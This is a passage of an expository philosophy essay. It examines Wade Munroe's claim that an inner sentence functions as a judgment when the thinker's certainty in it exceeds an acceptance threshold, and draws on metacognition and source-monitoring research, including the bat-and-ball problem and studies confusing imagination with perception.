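# Whether a feeling of rightness can make a mental state function as a judgment

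## What is a judgment, and what does it mean to monitor one's own thinking?

When the words "the shop is closed" go through a person's head, that person may be judging that the shop is closed, supposing it in order to plan around it, or only imagining it. The words and their meaning are the same in each case, so something else has to make the difference. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes held that the intellect supplies a complete content and that the will, in a separate act, assents to it or dissents from it. In *Thinking through talking to yourself*, the philosopher Wade Munroe (2023) gives a feeling much of the role that Descartes gave the will. On his account, a silently spoken sentence functions as a judgment when the thinker experiences it with enough certainty. Assessing that idea requires some terms from philosophy for the kinds of mental state involved,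 and some from psychology for the ways people keep track of how their thinking is going.

### Judgments and beliefs

A judgment is an event in which a person takes something to be true at a particular moment. Ball's *Judgment* illustrates this with a passage from *Lord of the Flies* in which Ralph glimpses a painted hunter, judges that it is Bill, and then decides that it is not. A standing belief, by contrast, is a lasting state, and the believer need not be thinking about it. Adults believe a vast number of things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out, and they can think about only a few of them at once. Someone who believes that the bakery is on the corner still believes it while asleep. Philosophers also call a judgment an "occurrent belief" to distinguish it from a standing one.

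Someone who judges that the shop is closed normally goes on believing it. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, describe this transition as familiar but hard to put into words: a person presents something to herself as true, and it sticks. Sometimes she already believed it. Ball considers the view that judging is the activation of belief, which allows for reaffirming an existing belief. A person can also judge something without clearly believing it. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they were not. He treats these as in-between cases, where it is not quite right to say that they have the belief or that they lack it. A theory of what makes a passing thought a judgment therefore still leaves open what someone believes over the years.

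### What a judgment does

Shah and Velleman argue that an affirmation counts as a judgment only if it aims at getting the truth right. If someone affirms that the shop is closed without regard to whether it is, she is telling herself a story or making a conjecture. They argue that regarding the content as true is not enough to distinguish judging from supposing, because a person who supposes or imagines that the shop is closed also regards it as true, in the sense that she represents it as how things are and not as something to bring about.

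Another answer looks at the thought's functional role, which consists of what typically causes it and what it typically causes in thought and action. Functionalists characterise mental states by such roles, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Five of the effects of a judgment matter most for Munroe's idea. The contrast with supposing is easiest to see in the case of a woman who is on her way to buy bread with a companion and thinks "the shop is closed".

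| Role | If she judges it | If she supposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending inquiry | She stops wondering whether the shop is open | She still does not know whether it is open |
| Prompting assertion | She tells her companion that it is closed | She talks about what they would do if it were |
| Serving as a premise | She infers that they will have no bread tonight | She infers that they would have no bread in that case |
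| Guiding action | She turns back | She keeps walking |
| Being stored as a belief | Next morning she still believes that it was closed | Next morning she remembers, at most, having considered it |

These effects are typical, but any one of them can fail to appear. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep the water off and would rather not get wet. A Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges were wrong in 1937 had good reason to keep quiet. So neither silence nor inaction shows that a person made no judgment. The functional view concerns the whole pattern of effects, given the person's other beliefs and desires.

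Philosophers disagree about how much of that pattern belongs to judgment alone. Shah and Velleman deny that the effect on action separates belief from similar states, because a person who assumes something is also disposed to behave as if it were true. In the 2025 draft *Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?*, Munroe argues that it does. Imagining that you are ten feet tall will not by itself make you duck under a door frame. You will duck only if you want to act as if you were that tall and also believe that someone that tall would need to duck, so what you imagine affects what you do only through a belief. The reply is convincing for imagination but less obviously so for working assumptions, which people do act on. Even there, though, one can say that the person believes the assumption is sensible to work with.

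### Committal and imaginative states

The same draft classes judgment as a committal state, meaning one that the mind relies on as accurate. An imaginative state has the same kind of content, but the mind does not rely on it as accurate. For example, judging that the shop is closed is committal, and merely entertaining the thought is its imaginative counterpart. Memory and perception also have imaginative counterparts. A person can picture a game of billiards with David Hume in 1733, including the click of the balls, without seeming to remember it. A reader can imagine the words on a page wiggling without taking them to move.

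The committal states in memory and perception are apparent memory and apparent perception. Philosophers usually hold that a person can remember only what really happened. But a false memory that seems genuine still guides what she says and does, and a state is committal because the person relies on it in this way.

The members of each pair differ in cognitive scope, meaning how widely a representation may affect inference and action. The draft compares imagination to an assumption in a formal proof. A logician who assumes P may derive Q from it, but outside the assumption she has established only that if P, then Q. Similarly, a person who imagines being ten feet tall may conclude that she would then have what it takes for professional basketball, but not that she actually has it. A judgment is not restricted in this way, so she can combine it with anything else she believes.

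### Thinking in words

Munroe's claim concerns inner speech, the silent talking to oneself that people describe as a little voice in the head. Philosophers disagree about whether inner speech is ever itself a thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) distinguishes the views that inner speech expresses thought, that it facilitates thought, and that it at least sometimes is thought. A philosopher may hold more than one of these views.

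Peter Carruthers holds that an inner sentence expresses a judgment or belief without being one. If he is right, the woman has already made her judgment elsewhere in her mind by the time she hears "the shop is closed" in her head, and a feeling attached to the words comes too late to make them a judgment. Defenders of facilitation give inner speech a larger role in thinking. In mental arithmetic, a person may repeat "six" to herself until she needs to carry it. Munroe argues that she keeps only the sound in working memory and must interpret it again as the number before she can go on, so she could not do the calculation without the inner word.

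Keith Frankish gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to a party with colleagues. He asks himself what it will be like, finds himself thinking that the tiresome Henry will probably be there, and silently refuses to go. Frankish regards these inner sentences as parts of the thinking, and some of them as commitments to oneself that bind later reasoning much as a promise to someone else would. This goes further than Munroe's view, which requires no such commitment, only that the sentence play the role of a judgment.

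Not all thought comes in words, however. The psychologists Russell Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey collected reports from people who described having a definite thought without being aware of any words or images carrying it. If those reports are accurate, some judgments probably happen without inner speech, and an account of how inner sentences become judgments would leave those out unless it extended to wordless thoughts.

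### Monitoring and control

Metacognition is, roughly, thinking about one's own thinking and regulating it. Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990) set out the framework that shaped its study. They divide cognition into an object-level, where remembering or problem-solving takes place, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. The object-level has no model of the meta-level in return. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, which updates the model. Control is the flow in the other direction, which changes the object-level process by starting, continuing or ending an action. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

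A student learning vocabulary sets a standard for how well she needs to know each word, studies one, and assesses how well she knows it. If her assessment falls short of the standard, she keeps studying the word, perhaps with another method. Once it reaches the standard, she moves to the next word. Her assessment is monitoring, and her decision to keep studying or move on is control.

None of this requires the assessment to be accurate. In one experiment from Nelson's laboratory, college students could study each item for as long as they liked, and were told to continue until they were sure they would get everything right on the coming test. They then recalled 49 per cent of the items. The result fits the idea that feeling sure makes people stop studying, even when the feeling is badly wrong. But some students may have grown tired of the task, and Nelson and Narens called for more research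 on motivation.

(Psychologists call the ratings they collect in such experiments "judgments", as in "judgments of learning". These are reports that a participant makes about her own memory, so they should not be confused with judgments in the philosophers' wider sense, most of which are about shops and weather.)

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits Asher Koriat and his colleagues with distinguishing two ways people monitor their thinking, one based on feelings and the other on concepts. Feeling-based monitoring draws on how the processing is going, such as how easily an answer comes. In concept-based monitoring, a person reasons from what she believes about herself. For example, someone who knows she is bad with names checks the list. Concepts can sometimes correct feelings, as when a reader finds a page hard going and tells herself that it is worth the effort. Some philosophers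 deny that a feeling counts as metacognitive unless the person also represents her own state of mind, but few would deny that the feelings occur. According to Koriat (2000), these feelings matter because they seem to guide behaviour.

### Feelings of knowing, certainty and rightness

Quiz shows offer a good example of the feeling of knowing. A contestant who waits until she has the answer may lose the question to someone faster, so she often presses the buzzer on a gut feeling that the answer will come. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian (2014), in *Epistemic feelings, epistemic emotions*, use this case. Nelson and Narens had suggested a similar one, in which people can tell fairly accurately whether they will be able to recall a fact, and can tell sooner than they can recall it.

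The feeling of certainty is a sense, varying in strength, that a thought one already has is correct. Arango-Muñoz once arrived at Madrid airport without his passport. He had been sure that he had packed it, and he still felt confident that he had seen it the night before, although everything now suggested that his memory was wrong. Two weeks later the hotel found the passport behind a table in his room. He was right that he had seen it, and had put it beside his luggage so as not to forget it, but he was wrong that he had packed it.

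Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian define the feeling of rightness as the experience that a piece of thinking, such as a decision or inference, has gone well. In reasoning experiments, it is the certainty people feel about the first answer that occurs to them. For example, someone asked for seven times eight may think of "fifty-six" and feel that there is nothing left to check.

The feeling of knowing cannot be what makes a thought a judgment, because it comes before the person has an answer to judge. It bears on what Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian call the selection problem, which is whether to rely on memory or look elsewhere. Feelings of certainty and rightness bear on the endorsement problem, which is whether to accept what memory has produced. That problem is much closer to the question of whether the woman outside the bakery judges that the shop is closed or merely has the sentence in her head.

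### Accompanying, causing or constituting

Suppose a shopper thinks "the shop is closed", feels sure, and turns back. The feeling might merely accompany her judgment. In that case, whatever leads her to judge, perhaps seeing a dark window, also makes her feel sure, and she would have turned back even without the feeling. Nelson and Narens describe a mechanism of this kind, a spy that has information about a system but no control over it.

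The feeling might instead cause her judgment. In that case there are two events, a feeling of certainty and then an act of assent like the one Descartes described. Something else could have produced the same assent, and a person could in principle feel entirely sure and still withhold assent.

The feeling might instead make the thought count as a judgment, with no further act required. On this constitutive view, the sentence already in her head becomes a judgment when she feels certain enough of it, just as a person becomes an adult by turning eighteen where that is the age of majority.

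Munroe's wording favours the constitutive view, since he writes that an inner sentence plays the role of a judgment "in virtue of" the certainty with which the thinker experiences it. But the claim has two parts that need different kinds of support. The first is that certainty makes the thought do what judgments do, such as ending the search for an answer. The second is that a thought that does those things is thereby a judgment.

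Psychology can test what certainty does. If people who feel surer also stop thinking sooner, that fits all three relations equally well. A more informative experiment would change how sure people felt without changing the thought or the evidence for it. If they then stopped sooner or later than before, the feeling would be doing more than accompanying the judgment. Even a clear result would hardly show whether the feeling causes a judgment or constitutes one, because the woman turns back either way. That depends on whether playing the role of a judgment is enough to make her thought one, or whether, as Shah and Velleman hold, the thought must also aim at getting it right about the shop.

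## How could a feeling of certainty make a thought function as a judgment?

In Nelson and Narens's model, a student stops studying a word when her sense of how well she knows it reaches the standard she has set. Munroe's model applies a similar comparison to a single inner sentence. If the thinker's certainty falls short of the standard, she is only entertaining the sentence rather than judging it to be true.

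Munroe builds on the work of the psychologists Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson. In *Meta-Reasoning* (2017), they use that term for the processes that monitor the progress of reasoning and problem-solving and regulate how much time and effort go into them. People usually experience this monitoring as feelings of certainty or uncertainty about how well their thinking has gone or will go. They rely on these feelings even though the cues behind them are not always reliable. Ackerman, in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments*, sums up the field in the phrase "monitoring drives control".

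A psychologist who finds that people keep working on a problem when they feel unsure need not take a view on whether those people had judged anything in the meantime. Munroe adds that the feeling settles whether the sentence in their heads was a judgment.

### From a sentence to a judgment

The process begins with a sentence in working memory, the short-term store for the few things a person is currently thinking about. Munroe, in *Inner Speech, Speech Acts, and the Metaphysics of Language*, explains that people produce inner speech much as they speak aloud. They plan the meaning, grammar and sound of the words, but suppress the movements that would make them audible. He also argues that people have less control over inner speech. Someone speaking aloud can plan the words silently beforehand and catch a slip by comparing what she hears with what she meant to say, but she has no second inner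 voice in which to plan or correct her inner speech. So "the shop is closed" may come to mind before she has any settled attitude to it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Munroe holds that such a sentence must represent how likely it is to be true, as well as its own sound and meaning, to qualify as a judgment. Peter Langland-Hassan had questioned whether one mental state could represent both the sound of a word and its meaning, since only convention connects the two. Munroe answers that a single state can ascribe several properties to one utterance. The woman outside the bakery represents an utterance as sounding a certain way, meaning that the shop is closed, and probably being true.

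Monitoring supplies the degree of certainty. In *Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?*, Munroe describes feelings of certainty as assessments of the steps a reasoner takes, and as assessments that need no concepts. The woman does not have to think "that was a sound inference" in order to feel that it was. One of the cues is processing fluency, the experienced ease with which she processes the thought, so an answer that comes easily tends to feel right. (The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the feeling as a cue to the monitoring system, whereas in the 2025 draft the feeling is what monitoring produces. Ackerman and Thompson's account fits the draft better.)

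Next comes a comparison with the acceptance threshold, the level of certainty a thought must exceed to function as a judgment. If c is the certainty with which a person experiences a sentence, and t is her acceptance threshold at that moment, the rule is:

*The sentence functions as a judgment if c > t.*

Munroe states the rule in words, and the notation is added here. It is not meant to imply that people consult a number or that c obeys the laws of probability. The rule assumes only that certainty comes in degrees and that some degree is enough.

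When a thinker's feeling of certainty about a sentence passes a threshold, she stops searching for an answer and can assert the sentence and reason from it. If the feeling is weaker, she keeps searching and does not assent.

The comparison of c with t must be an automatic process, not a judgment. In the 2025 draft, Munroe imagines someone who tries to overrule her own uncertainty by telling herself that she does believe the sentence. That second thought will function as a judgment only if she feels certain enough of it, and a third thought in support of the second would face the same condition. Likewise, if she first had to judge that she was certain enough, she would have to judge that she was certain enough of that too, and so on without end. A thermostat similarly compares the temperature with its setting without judging that the room is cold. Descartes thought every judgment required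 an act of will, but on this account none is needed, because the sentence starts to have the effects of a judgment once the certainty is high enough.

### The bat-and-ball problem

Munroe's main example comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is five cents, which makes the price of the bat $1.05. Many people answer ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

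Munroe points out that many people who get the answer wrong can easily do the arithmetic. In his account, "ten cents" comes to mind so quickly and easily that they feel strongly certain of it, and this feeling makes them stop looking for an answer before they check. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar account of hurried reasoning in general, in which the ease of a person's own response creates an illusion that it is correct.

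The example also suits Munroe's view of inner speech because it involves numbers. In *Talking to Ourselves*, he argues that people cannot think about whole numbers without number words or some other numerical code. If he is right, "the ball costs ten cents" may well be the thought itself rather than a translation of an earlier, wordless thought. He does not claim that all thinking works this way.

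Suppose that certainty runs from 0 to 1, and that a student hears the problem from a friend over lunch. Not much depends on her answer, so her threshold is 0.70 (all values here are invented). "Ten cents" occurs to her with a certainty of 0.85, which is above her threshold, so she gives it as her answer. Suppose instead that she first meets the problem in an exam that takes off marks for mistakes, where her threshold is 0.95. "Ten cents" occurs to her with the same certainty, but that is now below her threshold, so she keeps working.

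| What she thinks | Certainty (invented) | At lunch, threshold 0.70 | In the exam, threshold 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Ten cents", when it first occurs to her | 0.85 | Judgment: she answers | Entertained: she checks it |
| "Ten cents", after the total comes to $1.20 | 0.05 | She has already stopped | Entertained: she looks for another answer |
| "Five cents", when it first occurs to her | 0.60 | She has already stopped | Entertained: she checks it |
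| "Five cents", after the total comes to $1.10 | 0.98 | She has already stopped | Judgment: she writes it down |

Her first thought has the same words, meaning and certainty at lunch and in the exam. Only the threshold differs, so the thought is a judgment at lunch but not in the exam.

When her certainty about "ten cents" drops to 0.05, the rule implies only that she does not judge the answer to be right, not that she judges it to be wrong. To reject it, she must have a different thought, such as "it isn't ten cents", and be certain enough of that thought. Ackerman and Thompson recognise a separate feeling of error, which might well prompt such a thought.

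Some people are tempted to answer "ten cents" and still get the problem right. Munroe allows for them by saying that a thought with enough certainty plays the role of a judgment "by default". Suppose the student at lunch remembers that puzzles like this are usually traps. If she is certain enough of that, that thought also functions as a judgment, and it can lead her to redo the sum even though "ten cents" still feels right. So reflection can overrule a feeling of certainty, but only through thoughts that have themselves passed the threshold.

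This reply makes the model harder to test. Whenever someone resists a strong first feeling, a defender can say that the person felt certain enough of the thought that stopped them. To check that, an experimenter would have to measure the person's certainty about both the correcting thought and the first answer. It would also help to know how certain a correcting thought must be when the answer it opposes feels very certain, but the rule applies to each thought separately and so doesn't specify this.

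### What makes the role flexible

Munroe writes that monitoring and control determine a mental state's role in a "flexible and context sensitive" way. The flexibility comes from both the threshold and the person's certainty, which can change as they reason, as it did when the student added up the prices.

In the 2025 draft, Munroe mentions several things that affect how much evidence people require before they accept something. People trade accuracy against speed and effort, and they have motives unconnected with the evidence, such as keeping a good opinion of themselves or their place in a group. A student who prides herself on her arithmetic might accept "I got that right" on a weaker feeling than she would need for "I got that wrong". Ackerman has also proposed that this threshold falls the longer people work on a problem. Munroe suggests that sensitivity to such factors is a design feature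 rather than a fault, since people have to form beliefs with limited time and mental resources.

Munroe argues that the mind does not mark its judgments by some fixed feature, such as a special format. If it did, all this would be impossible. Judging and imagining have the same kind of content in the same language-like format, and both draw on the same capacity for combining concepts. Adding words to the sentence would not mark it as a judgment either. The student can say to herself "it is true that the ball costs ten cents" while merely entertaining the thought, for instance because she is wondering whether it is true.

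However, if an inner sentence also represents how likely it is to be true, a confident judgment differs in content from an idle thought. The student represents "ten cents" as very likely before she adds up the prices and as very unlikely afterwards, while the claim about the ball stays the same. But even this fuller content does not settle what kind of state she is in, because a certainty of 0.85 was enough for a judgment at lunch and too little for one in the exam.

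A threshold that changes with the situation also creates a difficulty. Suppose a man on his way to the airport thinks "the oven is off". He would tell his wife so if she asked, and he has already started planning his week on the assumption that the house is safe. But a fire would be a disaster, so he turns round to check. If his fear of a fire has raised a single threshold above his level of certainty, he no longer judges that the oven is off, even though he would still tell his wife that it is. Alternatively, he might have several thresholds. To use invented numbers again, 0.70 might be enough for telling someone and 0.99 for not going back to check. A certainty of 0.90 would then give the sentence one effect of a judgment but not another, and the rule would not determine whether he has judged that the oven is off.

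Munroe could reply that this is an in-between case, like those Schwitzgebel describes for belief, and that the man only partly judges. That seems reasonable, and the model would lose little except the sharp line between judging and not judging that a threshold seemed to offer. But anyone testing the model would need to measure more than one effect, because a person's willingness to stop looking may not show what she would assert or infer.

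Epistemologists call a similar rule for standing beliefs the Lockean thesis. It equates believing something with having a high enough degree of confidence in it, and it runs into trouble when people combine their beliefs. Suppose the student's threshold is 0.70, and she is certain to degree 0.80 that the train is on time and to the same degree that her friend is on it, so both thoughts count as judgments. If those figures match the real chances and the two facts are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. This is below her threshold, although she would naturally conclude from her two judgments that her friend is about to arrive.

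The problem is less serious for Munroe because his rule describes how thoughts come to function as judgments, not what it is rational to believe. The conclusion that her friend is about to arrive has its own feeling of certainty. If that feeling is strong enough, she judges that her friend is about to arrive, whatever the real odds. If she should have been less sure, the mistake is in her judgment and not in Munroe's rule.

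### Suppositions

Munroe holds that inner sentences can be suppositions as well as judgments. The simplest way to fit suppositions into the model would be to define them as inner sentences with too little certainty. He comes close to this in the 2025 draft, where he says the mind treats an uncertain thought as if the person were merely entertaining it.

But people can suppose things they are certain of. A teacher who knows that the ball costs five cents may say to herself "suppose it costs five cents" to work out how to show the class that the answer fits. Although her certainty is far above any threshold she might have, she is using the sentence here as a supposition, and she would use it the same way if she were unsure of it.

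The rule can also misclassify what people infer from a supposition. In the exam, the student tries out "the ball costs ten cents" and infers "the bat costs $1.10". Her inference is correct, and she can feel quite sure of it. If her feeling is only about that inference, as the draft suggests, then c is high and the rule makes "the bat costs $1.10" a judgment. But she judges only that the bat would cost $1.10 if the ball cost ten cents.

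One possible solution is to treat c as the student's sense of how likely the sentence is to be true, which fits the Stanford Encyclopedia's report of Munroe's view. "The bat costs $1.10" then gets a low value, because it depends on an answer she does not trust. This handles the student's case but not the teacher's, because the teacher's supposition is true and feels true.

The draft's idea of cognitive scope covers both cases. Munroe thinks the mind determines a thought's scope using source tags, which are labels it assigns according to where the thought seems to come from. The teacher and the student are both working inside a supposition, so what they infer applies only within it, however certain it feels. To reach a conclusion outside the supposition, the student has to form the conditional that if the ball cost ten cents, the total would be $1.20. She can judge that conditional outright.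 Since the problem gives the total as $1.10, she can then judge that the ball does not cost ten cents.

With this addition, a sentence functions as a judgment if c > t and the thinker is not keeping it inside a supposition. Munroe's wording leaves room for the extra condition, since he writes that feelings of certainty determine how a thought functions only "in part", and that control also plays a role, along with monitoring. But it means that certainty alone does not separate judging from supposing. In the teacher's case, the difference seems to depend mostly on her purpose in raising the sentence.

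The rule also doesn't distinguish between the different kinds of thoughts that fall below the threshold. The student might be testing "ten cents" as a hypothesis, asking herself whether it is right, or hearing it repeat in her head like a line from a song. She isn't judging that the answer is ten cents in any of these cases, but she is doing something different in each. The model offers an account of how judgments differ from other thoughts, but it needs more than a degree of certainty to explain how those other thoughts differ from each other.

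### A weak and a strong reading

On a weak reading, Munroe claims only that enough certainty causes a thought to do what judgments do. A strong reading adds that judging consists in having a thought that plays this role because of the certainty.

Munroe needs the strong reading to support the main thesis of *Thinking through talking to yourself*, that inner sentences can "constitute" judgments. The threshold rule alone does not establish this, because it only specifies when a sentence functions as a judgment. A crate can function as a table, but people may disagree about whether it is one. Functionalists will grant that whatever functions as a judgment is a judgment, but others will want an argument.

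The 2025 draft needs only the weak reading, which even someone who thinks that a judgment must aim at the truth could accept. In it, Munroe tries to explain why people cannot believe things at will, in a way that philosophers can accept whatever they think belief is. He compares this to the fact that pigs and dogs cannot produce fertile offspring together. If a species is defined as a group whose members can breed with one another and not with outsiders, this is true by definition. But the definition does not explain why the egg of one and the sperm of the other fail to combine. A biologist has to look at the cells to explain that. Similarly, Munroe argues, no definition of belief explains why a person cannot decide to give a thought the effects that beliefs have, but a mechanism that responds to certainty might.

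The two readings differ in cases where something other than certainty gives a thought its role. Suppose a hypnotist gets the student to stop working, answer "ten cents" and calculate her change accordingly, without making her feel any surer. The weak reading leaves open whether she has judged that the ball costs ten cents, because it only describes what certainty does when it is present. On the strong reading she has not, because the thought didn't get its role from certainty. Many functionalists would disagree and count her thought as a judgment with an unusual cause.

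If a defender of the strong reading drops the requirement about causes and counts any thought with the right effects as a judgment, certainty is no longer part of what judging is. It is only how human thoughts usually come to have those effects. The defender must then argue separately that certainty produces those effects and that having them makes a thought a judgment.

People who reject Munroe's view of inner speech altogether can also accept the weak reading. Carruthers holds that an inner sentence can express a judgment but can't be one. He could agree that the student stops because "ten cents" feels right, and still hold that her judgment about the ball is a separate mental state.

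## How does the mind tell what it believes from what it only imagines?

A teacher can be certain that the ball costs five cents and still say to herself "suppose the ball costs five cents," so a lack of certainty cannot be what makes her thought a supposition. Munroe proposes that the mind also keeps track of where its thoughts come from. In *Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?*, he makes this part of a general account of how people distinguish what they believe, remember and perceive from what they imagine, and uses that account to explain why nobody can believe something just by deciding to.

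### The mental state identification problem

A man on his way to work pictures himself locking his front door. He may be remembering it or only imagining it. Either way, he builds the picture from the same materials, such as traces of earlier mornings and a general idea of how people lock up. Munroe cites research in which imagining something activated many of the same brain areas as perceiving it, and remembering events relied on much the same activity as inventing them. Judging and imagining in words overlap in a similar way.

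Munroe concludes that nothing in the make-up of a mental state settles whether it is committal or imaginative, and he calls this the mental state identification problem. When "the shop is closed" comes to mind, the thinker may be recalling a belief, she may have just inferred the sentence using rules she follows but cannot state, or she may have put the concepts together with little regard for her evidence. The words are the same in each case, but she can rely on the sentence only if she recalled or inferred it. Her mind therefore has to infer the state's source, which is Munroe's term for the kind of causal history that produced it, and assign a source tag. The tag determines the sentence's cognitive scope.

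Seeing something and imagining it activate overlapping brain areas, but this does not show that the two states are identical. Imagining usually activates sensory areas much more weakly, which may be why people seldom confuse the two. Munroe can accept this, because the mind still has to use the difference in strength as a clue to where an image came from.

### How people work out where a memory came from

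Munroe takes the idea of source monitoring from the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) argue that people infer a memory's origin from what the memory is like, not from an "abstract tag or label" attached to it. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and who may conclude that she heard it on the radio. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for deciding whether something happened or was only imagined. Everyone does this on occasion, for instance when deciding whether they took a pill or only thought about taking it.

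For the man and his front door, the main cues would be these:

| Cue | Suggests that he locked it | Suggests that he imagined it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and place | The picture belongs to this morning, just after the phone rang | It belongs to no particular morning |
| Sensory detail | He recalls the key sticking | He has only a vague image of a door |
| Emotion | He recalls being annoyed at the key | He recalls no particular feeling |
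| Traces of mental work | He recalls no effort in forming the picture | He recalls trying to picture it |
| Ease | The parts of the scene bring each other to mind | He has to put the scene together |

None of these cues is decisive. *Monitoring what is real* describes two ways people might use them, either by weighting and combining them or by comparing the memory with similar earlier ones. General knowledge also matters. As *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* points out, anyone who seems to remember a flying pig can conclude that she imagined it, since pigs cannot fly.

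Ease matters most to Munroe's argument. A person stores the parts of a real event in memory together, so recalling one tends to bring back the others. Inventing an event takes more effort, because the person must connect parts that have no such links and suppress the ones that come to mind automatically. The ease with which an event comes to mind is therefore some evidence that it happened.

Munroe gives a similar reason for beliefs, using a comparison with grammar. A speaker can easily read a grammatical sentence she has never seen, because it follows rules she has mastered. Likewise, he suggests, a conclusion should come to her easily if it follows from what she believes by rules she accepts. The comparison makes it plausible that ease is useful evidence about beliefs as well as memories, but most research on source monitoring concerns events and objects, and it is mainly Munroe who extends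 it to thoughts in words.

### When people mistake the source

People often merge parts of different memories into one, which they would seldom do if memories came with reliable labels of their source. A woman may clearly remember her brother dancing at a wedding he never attended, because she saw him dance in the same suit at another one. Psychologists call this a conjunction error. In a common laboratory version, someone who has studied the words "blackmail" and "jailbird" wrongly recognises "blackbird". In *Individual Differences in Disqualifying Monitoring Underlie False Recognition*, Ball, Robison and colleagues (2021) trace such errors to differences in how well people rule out an item by recalling something that conflicts with it. This suggests that the errors involve a failure of monitoring as well as of storage.

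Ease can mislead people too. *Source Memory for Mental Imagery* cites several studies in which people more often confused imagined items with seen ones when the items were easy to imagine or the images were vivid. Munroe's account predicts this, although vivid images also contain more sensory detail, which is a separate cue. In three studies in Henkel and Franklin's *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, people were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object if it resembled something they had seen. The more similar objects they had seen, the more mistakes they made. So a person who pictures a lollipop may later think she saw one partly because she saw a magnifying glass.

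These mistakes all concern memory. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, studied perception as it happens. Participants watched flickering visual noise and tried to detect a faint pattern of slanted stripes. In some blocks of trials, they also imagined the pattern they were looking for. In others, they imagined stripes at right angles to it, or nothing. After each trial, they reported whether the pattern had been on the screen and rated their confidence on a slider.

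The researchers measured how readily participants answered "yes" separately from how well they could tell whether the pattern was there. A lower value of the first measure, called the decision criterion, means that a person says "yes" more readily. Among the 102 people in the first experiment, the average criterion was 0.22 when they imagined nothing and 0.01 when they imagined the pattern they were looking for. Among the 111 people in the second, it was 0.35 and 0.23 respectively. Imagining that pattern did not measurably change how well they detected it, but it apparently made them count some of what they imagined as evidence of something on the screen.

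If participants had noticed this happening, they should have been less confident in their "yes" answers while imagining the pattern, but they were not. Their standards for high and low confidence shifted along with their readiness to say "yes", and in the second experiment they were more confident in those answers when imagining the pattern. The evidence on confidence is weaker than the evidence on the answers. The rise in confidence was not statistically significant in the first experiment, and Dijkstra and colleagues call their conventional tests of the ratings inconclusive. They rely more on a statistical model, whose results in both experiments were consistent with participants not noticing.

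The finding supports Munroe's claim that people have to infer the source of what they experience. It also fits the threshold rule, since participants who felt sure they had seen the pattern reported it. But it means certainty cannot serve as a check on source monitoring. If someone counts an image as part of what she sees, the mistake makes her more certain. The account therefore works only if the mind uses other cues to work out the source, and if it gets the source wrong, strong certainty will make the error harder to notice.

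Participants knew they were imagining, because the researchers had told them to, and the image affected only how they interpreted a very faint display. They did not rate how sure they were that the image was imaginary, so the experiments do not show whether people feel less certain of a sentence when they know they have made it up.

Many participants suspected afterwards that imagining had influenced them. Of the 51 people who answered a question about this in the first experiment, 24 thought it had, 19 were unsure and 8 thought it had not. In the second experiment, participants also tended to report, correctly, that imagining the target made them more inclined to say "yes". But their estimates of the size of this effect were not significantly related to its actual size or to their confidence ratings. They may have inferred the influence only when asked about it. If they suspected it earlier,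 the suspicion did little to correct the feeling on each trial.

### When the source does not settle the scope

Even if the mind always identified the source of its information correctly, it would still need to decide what to rely on. *Memory of Fictional Information* points out that a single source can contain both fact and fiction. A children's book may teach readers about whales and also feature one that talks, so readers can't decide what to believe just by knowing that it came from the book. People also know that unicorns are fictional without remembering where they learned it.

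Imagination can also be a good source of beliefs. Myers, in *Imaginative Beliefs*, describes a woman called Madelyn who imagines pouring leftover soup into a container. In her imagination the soup fits, so she concludes that it really will and reaches for the container. She forms the image deliberately, but it depends on what she can see and remember, so she would have imagined something different if there had been more soup. Myers argues that her imagining is itself a belief. He distinguishes a state's format, such as imagery, from the attitude a person takes to its content. On his view, a state can have the format of imagination and still be something the person takes to be true.

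Munroe could reply that Madelyn has inferred the result by rules she accepts, and that the mind tags it accordingly. This seems right, but it means a source tag has to reflect whether the person had good grounds for what she imagined, as well as whether the image came from her eyes or her imagination. Experiments in which people confuse seen and imagined objects show that people infer where an image came from, but show less about how they judge whether their grounds are good.

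Imagining something can also affect people who know it is imaginary. Rivadulla-Duró (2025), in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, collects many examples. In one study, 47.4 per cent of homeowners who had imagined using a cable television service later signed up for it, compared with 19.5 per cent of those who had only heard about its features. People who fear dogs can become less afraid by repeatedly imagining a friendly one, even though they know it isn't real. Rivadulla-Duró proposes that the mind forms associations from mental images much as it does from perceptions, whatever their source.

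However, the homeowners did not come to believe that they already had cable television. Imagining it changed their attitudes and later behavior, but they did not use what they imagined as a premise outside the imagined scenario. Munroe's idea of scope is consistent with these cases if it concerns what people infer from a thought and how they act on its content, but not if it means that a thought tagged as imaginary has no other lasting effects.

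### Does the mind rely on its thoughts by default?

Source tags could work in two ways. A thought might have no general influence until the mind approves it, or it might have general influence unless the mind restricts it. Munroe favors the second view. He quotes the philosopher Peter Geach's remark that "thought is by nature assertoric", meaning that to think something is to treat it as true unless other thoughts prevent this. He also draws on John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argue that a simple mind without monitoring would use whatever information it contained, because it would have no way to hold a thought back.

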